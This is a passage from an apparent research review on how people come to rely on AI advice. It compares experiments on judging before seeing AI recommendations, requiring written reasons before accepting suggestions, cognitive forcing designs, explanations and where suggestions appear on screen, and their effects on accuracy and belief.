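Practice could do little to improve people's skill in the tissue task, because those working alone already got over 90 per cent of the critical samples right. Those who followed the AI had the skill but evidently didn't use it. With the faces, people did have their own answer to compare with the AI's, and they kept it in two-thirds of the disagreements. But they couldn't find out who was right, because the faces had disappeared after half a second and people's judgements were unreliable to begin with. The first group's answers were only 63 per cent accurate. If a partner who seems competent keeps saying "sad" when you say "happy", you might reasonably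 suspect that you are missing some sadness. Glickman and Sharot similarly say that learning the bias can be rational for someone who thinks the AI is better at the task.

Ambiguity probably explains why participants in the face task took on so much of the model's bias. In the tissue experiments, the AI was wrong about every critical sample, and people who had used it later made 13 to 26 percentage points more errors on their own than people who hadn't. That is a smaller share of the AI's bias than the three-quarters people had taken on by the end of the face task. The comparison isn't exact, because Glickman and Sharot measured the shift in judgments while their model was still giving answers, whereas Vicente and Matute measured errors after removing theirs.

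Exposure to the AI's answers also matters. Errors increased during the AI phase of Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, as did the drift in the experiment with faces. By the 200th set of faces, a participant had already seen 199 of the model's answers, so even a first judgement made before seeing the model's answer to that set was not independent of the model. Answering first can keep people from copying the model's current answer, but it can't undo what they have learned from earlier ones.

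Feedback might help people resist a biased AI's errors. Neither team told participants during the main task whether they were right, so people with a biased partner had no outside standard to correct themselves by. Vicente and Matute gave feedback in the practice rounds of their 2026 experiments, where participants had to correct any mistake before going on. Those who then used the AI without a warning still repeated its errors afterwards. A few corrected examples at the start are evidently not enough, but nobody has tested feedback throughout the task with these pictures.

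Answering first may still help. Glickman and Sharot had no group that saw the model's answer first, and such a group might have shifted further. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, everyone also made choices unaided before a simulated AI changed them. Researchers would have to randomise the order to measure its effect.

### Experiments that change the order

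In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave its own rating, which contradicted the statements in the last case. Half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating and half afterwards. At another step, everyone could confirm or modify the AI's rating.

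Before seeing the AI's mistake, 49 of the 74 people who judged first gave the right rating. After seeing it, only 32 (43 per cent) did, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw the AI's rating first. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31 per cent of those who judged first and 30 per cent of the others got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's rating.

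The AI made more people doubt their verdict than reverse it. In the first experiment, 32 of the 74 people who had judged first ended up choosing "medium", while only ten ended up with the AI's rating. Counting only agreement with the AI would therefore have missed most of its influence. In the second experiment, people also rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 without the AI's assessment on the screen. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who had just seen the AI's contrary view gave a rating of 28, compared with 18 among people who had not seen it yet. But Agudo and colleagues didn't ask those who judged first for another such rating after the AI had contradicted them, so we can't tell from this experiment whether judging first would have reduced the shift.

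Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a much clearer benefit. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan revised them so that half agreed with a panel of experts and half contained a mistake. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that this pupil wasn't engaged.

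| Final plan and reason both right | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading recommendation | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Good recommendation | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Judging first nearly doubled the odds of a right answer after a misleading recommendation (odds ratio 1.91, interval 1.41 to 2.59). After such recommendations, people who judged first copied both the plan and the reason from the AI in 26 per cent of their answers, compared with 47 per cent among people who saw the AI first. They were also no less accurate than a group without AI, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest loss. The two groups that used AI were about equally confident in their wrong answers, at 63 and 65 out of 100.

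Chance may partly explain why judging first worked for trainee teachers but not for people judging guilt. The first experiment by Agudo and colleagues was so small that it could have missed a benefit as large as the one in Yan's study, though the second would probably have revealed one. Differences between the tasks also matter. Yan's participants had to choose a reason as well as an answer, so they had something more specific to compare with the AI's argument than a rating such as "low". They also gave a fresh final answer, whereas Agudo's participants started from the AI's rating and had to decide whether to change it.

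Yan didn't fully isolate the effect of order. People who saw the AI first also received a neutral prompt to reread the scenario, and only the other group had to answer without help. The study was not preregistered, and the same panel of experts approved both the answers and the recommendations. The main results are also about the answers people gave during the task, which may differ from what they went on to believe.

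The evidence on attitudes comes from shopping. *First Impressions (2026)* randomised whether people read an AI summary before or after user reviews, then measured their attitude and their intention to buy. Both followed the AI summary more closely when people read it first, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. People who read the summary second had started with other people's opinions instead of working out their own, so the result supports reading the evidence before the summary more than it supports judging first.

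The evidence on disputed political questions is only indirect. The autocomplete study asked for people's opinions weeks in advance and still found a shift, but it had no comparison group that wasn't asked. Röttger and colleagues had people write out their own views before seeing the AI's version, which they seldom edited. The AI's version distorted their views even when the analysis left out cases in which writers said they knew little about the issue, cared little about it or weren't confident. Writing down a considered opinion evidently doesn't make people defend its details. But nobody in that study saw the AI's text first, so it can't show whether writing first made a difference.

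Making AI available only on request is another possible remedy, since it leaves people free to think first. But unlike a rule that they answer first, it doesn't ensure that they do. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who merely had the option of asking an AI system almost stopped saying that they didn't know.

### What commitment costs

Once people have given an answer, they may stick to it even when the AI is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP (2026)* studied how people revise a judgement after a recommendation from an algorithm whose workings they can't see. They tended to stay close to their first judgement, and how they revised it depended on how confident they had been and whether the advice confirmed or contradicted them. Relying on confidence is sensible if confident people are usually right, but otherwise it leads them to keep wrong answers as well as right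 ones.

Yan's results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the recommendation was misleading and lowered it by 1.0 point when it was good. If a share q of recommendations is misleading, judging first breaks even when

16.2 × q = 1.0 × (1 − q)

which gives q = 1/17.2, or about 6 per cent. With an assistant that is wrong more often than that, people should judge first. With one that is wrong less often, they would do slightly better to look at its answer straight away, and would save time as well.

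The loss of accuracy when recommendations are good is much less certain than this suggests. After adjustment for how well people did before the experiment, the odds ratio for good recommendations was 0.82, a loss of about 4.5 points. Judging first would then improve overall accuracy if more than about 22 per cent of recommendations were misleading. At the unfavourable end of the interval (0.60), the loss would be about 12 points, and more than two-fifths of recommendations would have to be misleading. Half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment were misleading, so judging first was bound to look good on average there. A trainee teacher whose assistant seldom makes such mistakes might not become more accurate by judging first, but might still get practice in making the judgement.

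The effect of writing down an opinion first is harder to assess when there is no right answer. Suppose Maya writes that the road charge is unfair to night-shift workers, then reads an assistant's case for the charge. If her opinion moves less than it would have otherwise, she may have compared the assistant's arguments with her own and found them weak, or she may not want to contradict what she wrote five minutes ago. Jakesch and colleagues feared the second effect when they decided not to ask for opinions in advance. A study would need both sound and unsound arguments to distinguish the two explanations, since only people who were comparing arguments would resist the unsound ones more.

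## Interfaces that slow down or require reasons for acceptance

An interface can ask users to commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion. It can also step in later, when they are about to accept the suggestion, by making them wait or write down why they want the change. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested written reasons in *Think Before You Accept*. They mixed good suggestions with bad ones, so their experiment can distinguish between users getting better at telling the two apart and users becoming more reluctant to accept any suggestion.

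### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

The experiment was part of a data science course at an American university. Students had 20 minutes to take a position in a debate about teaching methods and propose a way to test it with data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for revising each draft, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory to support the student's hypothesis and cited references that didn't exist. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted a possible result, and the fourth advised putting the hypothesis after a long background section. All students saw a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

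One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Difference | 16 points | 45 points |

With the requirement, acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly from 81 per cent, though not significantly, and the interval allows for a drop of about five points at most. If the requirement had only made students more cautious, they would have rejected more of the sound suggestions too. Acceptance of these would have dropped to about 61 per cent if the odds had fallen as much as they did for flawed suggestions. Acceptance fell for all four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on one particularly obvious mistake.

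A third group of 66 students got the usual "apply all of these?" question and could accept all, some or none of the suggestions. A configuration error prevented those who chose "some" from selecting more than one, so the researchers used only the initial choice between all, some and none. In this group, 32 per cent accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 31 per cent of the students who decided on each suggestion separately and 16 per cent of those who wrote reasons. Extra clicks alone seem to have made no difference. Having to give reasons apparently halved the share of students who accepted everything, although the difference between 31 and 16 per cent was not quite statistically significant (p = .068).

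Writing reasons also takes time. Students who didn't accept everything spent a median of about five minutes on the decisions when they had to give reasons, and about two minutes when they didn't. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra three minutes, or from students guessing that a teacher who asks for reasons has hidden some mistakes. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion explains the result, because suspicious students should also have rejected more of the sound suggestions. That argument is fair, but it doesn't rule out an effect of time, since people who look at a suggestion for longer may judge it better even if they write nothing. The researchers suggest comparing the requirement with a neutral writing task of the same length.

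### Reasons that explain little

Many of the reasons had little substance. Students who accepted flawed suggestions most often wrote something like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without considering the specific case. One student, for example, accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary".

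Only 14 of the 64 students questioned whether the invented theory was true. One tried to verify it and wrote that the journal name "itself sounds fabricated". Another 18 students rejected the theory solely because it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, with one asking, "Why would I propose evidence that goes against that?"

These 18 students count as discerning in the results, but they might have rejected a real theory for the same reason. The experiment could hardly have revealed this, because the sound suggestion about theory was meant to strengthen the student's own hypothesis. A student who accepted whatever agreed with them could have judged both suggestions correctly. On a disputed question, someone with this habit would reject an opponent's true claims along with the false ones, and would accept any false claim that supported their own side.

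Students did better with the misinterpreted result than with a fake theory. Most of those who rejected the result identified the mistake in its logic, which they could find by thinking about it. To recognise a fake theory, they had to know the literature or look the theory up. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring reasons will mainly help students who already know the subject, but they couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous.

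The researchers measured which suggestions students accepted. They didn't assess whether the revised proposals were better, and they didn't ask students whether they believed the theory or had changed their position on the teaching debate.

### Where cognitive forcing comes from

Cognitive forcing interfaces make users think before they can accept AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors tried to prevent hasty diagnoses with checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and rules that made them exclude an alternative first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

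The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate.

The researchers tried three forcing designs. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered first and could then revise their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some people had no AI.

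| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, its users still did much worse than people working alone. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy with the forcing designs would have dropped by roughly five points when it was right. Unlike Tao's students, these users seem to have rejected some good advice along with the bad, although a loss this small could be due to chance. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, and none of them asked for a reason.

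Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust and willingness to use the system were often not significantly lower. The conclusion is based mainly on a correlation: when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. They rated each design after using it, so catching the AI's mistakes may have lowered their ratings.

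Users' dislike of such designs could still limit their use. One expert quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM) thinks that professionals in medicine or law may tolerate them, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort improves their decisions.

The researchers also report that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking more, but the evidence for this is weak. They split participants into two halves on this trait and analysed each separately. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who got the whole answer right, including the best replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent in the half that enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not significant. Chance could easily explain the difference between these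 two gains. The share who correctly chose the ingredient to replace rose about equally in the two halves, from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26. The halves differed more clearly in how they felt about the designs. Only those who enjoyed thinking more trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

### Explanations as a safeguard

The ordinary designs explained each suggestion, which many researchers had expected to work as a safeguard because people who see an AI's reasoning should be able to notice when it is bad. But Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong. It also cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which links to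 sources, unlike explanations, helped people reject a language model's wrong answers.

Explanations reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions in two experiments reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and Tag, 2025). In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 different people corrected spelling and grammar. Each suggestion came with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The researchers hoped that partial explanations would make people work out the rest for themselves. Partial explanations did reduce overreliance, but full explanations reduced it more.

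The results probably differ because some explanations make a mistake easier to find. Anyone can check an explained route against the network. In the meal experiment, the explanation gave figures for the suggested replacements, but the only sign of a mistake was that the AI's list left out an ingredient on the plate. Explanations like this give people more to read without helping them find the mistake.

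People's opinions of explanations are also a poor guide to the explanations' effects. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people saw a claim, the evidence, and an AI's verdict with or without an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found that people considered the explanations helpful, but the explanations changed neither their confidence nor their trust. Participants said they used the explanations somewhat more when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent), which suggests they were slightly able to tell the difference.

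### Which questions make people think

Asking users a question is a lighter form of forcing than making them justify every decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of question in a study of 214 people. In five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, participants saw an AI's plan for the text and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. Others had to pick the most important step and imagine what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

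People asked to look for assumptions accepted faulty plans and drafts significantly less often than people asked to imagine a step failing. But neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked, so the raw figures don't show that either question is better than none. Participants still found the question about a step failing more helpful.

In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions question more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question (odds ratio 0.45). But in their raw figures, the group asked that question was the most accurate. The adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups. It also makes tasks with errors look easier than tasks without them, while the raw figures show the opposite. Most likely, the analysis mistakenly modelled the odds of inaccurate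 feedback. If so, the assumptions question improved accuracy, but the researchers would have to confirm that the mistake occurred.

Some questions from an assistant make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people evaluate an assistant's plans for everyday decisions, such as getting a smart lock installed. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, as many commercial assistants now do. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling the installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

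People who had answered the assistant's questions accepted 52 per cent of the faulty plans unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct plans (76 against 61 per cent) and spent an average of 55 seconds reading, compared with 81. They accepted faulty plans more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60 per cent) than when it was elsewhere (43 per cent). The assistant followed their answers, so its plans suited them better, which could justify accepting more of the correct plans but not plans that missed a deadline. Answering probably made people feel that the assistant had understood them. Making users do some work is therefore not enough, since these questions directed their attention to what they wanted, whereas Tao's students had to think about whether a suggestion was any good.

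Designers have also built assistants that use Socratic questioning, in which the AI asks about the user's reasoning instead of supplying an answer. The results vary with the task. A question can help someone find a flaw in a statement they are looking at, but it can't supply a fact they don't know. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI framed its feedback as questions than when it explained the flaw. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people answered questions, read an AI's response and could then change their answers. They changed 62.8 per cent of their answers after Socratic questions and 79.8 per cent after the AI answered directly. Only 6.7 per cent of those who changed an answer after Socratic questions arrived at the right one, compared with 55.8 per cent after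 direct answers.

A Socratic assistant can also steer people. The software in *Critical Inker* (2026) first lists the logical flaws it finds in an essay, then asks questions that lead the writer to notice them. If Maya's assistant questioned only her objections to the road charge, she might end up with a one-sided essay even though she did all the reasoning herself.

### Changing where suggestions appear

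Other designs change where AI text appears on the screen instead of adding a step. In an ordinary chat window, a writer who asks for feedback gets a list of comments and has to find the passages they refer to, or paste in a rewritten version. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that attaches each comment to the relevant words. Its users made more targeted revisions than people using a chat window, and felt more control over the text and more ownership of it. They also found the work more demanding. Lou and colleagues suggest that attached comments could reduce overreliance, but more targeted revisions aren't evidence of this, since a person can revise precisely while following bad advice.

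Bhat and colleagues found that inline suggestions capture writers' attention while they are still deciding what to say. Moving the suggestions to a side panel might therefore reduce belief shift, but nobody appears to have tested this. The editor in *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), designed for writing about gratitude, offers inline text after a pause of about a second and broader suggestions in a side panel on request. Because writers have both, their use of the editor can't show which placement is better.

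*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a sidebar with bars showing how closely a writer's text resembles the AI's. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. They used the bars to decide when to paraphrase or stop consulting the AI, and one felt reassured that they relied on the AI less than they had thought. This reassurance could be false, because paraphrasing makes a text look less like the AI's but keeps the AI's ideas. Bhat and colleagues interviewed a writer who did this.

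Showing several alternatives at once should make it clearer that the first suggestion is not the only option. In *It makes you think* (2025), a study of 24 people drawing up shortlists, an AI showed critiques of its own suggestions along with alternatives. Participants said they thought more critically, but the researchers left measuring the effect to later work. The alternatives would also have to differ in substance, because five versions of the case for a road charge would offer different wording but no objections.

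Many designers aim to preserve writers' feeling that a text is theirs. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, gave 176 people an editor that suggested one short sentence at a time, and only when they asked. Participants still felt less ownership of texts they wrote with the editor than of an email they wrote alone, a drop of 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The assisted texts were proposals and cover letters, so some of this drop may come from the type of text. For a random half of participants, the AI imitated their style. This restored about 0.43 points of ownership, but it also increased the share of text they took from the AI by about five percentage points.

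Feeling that a text is one's own therefore doesn't show that the writer was independent of the AI, and may even make the AI's influence harder to resist. In experiments by Trouche and colleagues, people favoured numbers they took for their own. If they do the same with arguments, an assistant that imitates Tomas's style could persuade him more easily than one that sounds like a stranger. Zhang and colleagues recommend five design patterns for protecting authorship, including matching the writer's voice, keeping suggestions short, and making AI text visibly different until the writer accepts it. They didn't test whether any of these patterns protects people's opinions.

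### What a required reason might do to belief

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to an interface that delays acceptance or requires reasons and measured their opinions before and after, though several come close. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) measured 200 people's opinions and their confidence in them before and after they discussed a topic with an AI, but it varied how much the AI flattered them, not the interface. It also collected drafts from 198 people in a separate writing study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did test an interface feature, a banner disclosing a chatbot's instructions. The banner reduced attitude change, but it gave people information without making them stop and think.

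*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how detailed and how confident an AI's answers were. Detailed answers changed people's beliefs more, and low-confidence answers changed them less than medium- or high-confidence ones. Low confidence also made people more likely to move away from the AI's position. An interface that displays uncertainty could therefore weaken persuasion, but this would be useful only if the AI were less certain when it was wrong. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed dilemmas with an AI "thinking partner" instructed not to recommend actions or argue for any values. Their own value priorities still shifted temporarily towards a more personal focus, so an assistant can influence users even when it leaves the decision to them.

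Nobody knows whether requiring reasons would protect opinions as well as it protected Tao's students from bad suggestions. It may not, because writing in favour of an idea can persuade the writer. Having to write an objection may strengthen people's resistance to a suggestion they reject, but those who accept it have to argue for it and may end up believing it more firmly than if they had just pressed a key.

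These effects could cancel out. Suppose an assistant suggests a sentence in favour of the road charge, and people accept it as often as Tao's students accepted flawed suggestions. Without a written reason, accepting the sentence moves a person's opinion 0.2 points towards the charge, and reading and rejecting it moves their opinion 0.1 points. Writing a reason doubles the effect of accepting and removes the effect of rejecting.

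| Hypothetical group | Share accepting | Shift if they accept | Shift if they reject | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 65% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.165 |
| Reason required | 41% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.164 |

Acceptance falls by more than a third, but the average opinion shifts just as much. The requirement only divides people more sharply into those who are persuaded and those who aren't. With other numbers, the average shift could rise or fall, and we can't tell which from acceptance rates alone.

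Students who gave thin reasons such as "worth adding" hadn't come up with any arguments, so they had given themselves little new reason to believe the suggestion. But they had endorsed it in writing, which might be enough to affect their opinion if people infer what they think from what they do. Writing objections doesn't necessarily protect people either. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, participants who defended their own opinion against a chatbot still moved towards its side, though only on the issue they had discussed, not on three others.

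An interface might avoid this problem by asking users for the best objection to a suggestion before they decide, whereas Tao's students accepted or rejected a suggestion first and then defended their choice. Even users who went on to accept the suggestion would then have written something against it. The assumptions question used by Ghosh and colleagues is a mild version of this. However, requiring an objection could turn people against sound suggestions.

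Tao's classroom procedure could test both instructions with few changes. The AI's suggestions would favour one side of the teaching debate, using both sound and unsound arguments. Some students would write no reason, some would write a reason for their decision, and some would write an objection before deciding. All of them would state their position on the debate weeks before the class and again weeks after it.
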